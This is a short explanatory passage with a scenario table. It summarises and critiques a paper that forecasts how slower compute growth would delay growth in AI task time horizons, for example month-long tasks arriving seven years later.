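| All three trends continue | 11 times a year | 2.9 years |
| Investment flat, algorithms unaffected | 4.5 times a year | 4.6 years |
| Investment flat, algorithms slow in proportion | 2.1 times a year | 9.3 years |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill and two colleagues, argues that algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, this means that slower growth in compute would cause a proportional slowdown in the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's compute projections, the model predicts that AI would become able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

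The model assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, so it can't settle the dispute over whether they can. It also has trouble explaining why time horizons grew faster from 2024, when growth in training compute had not sped up.
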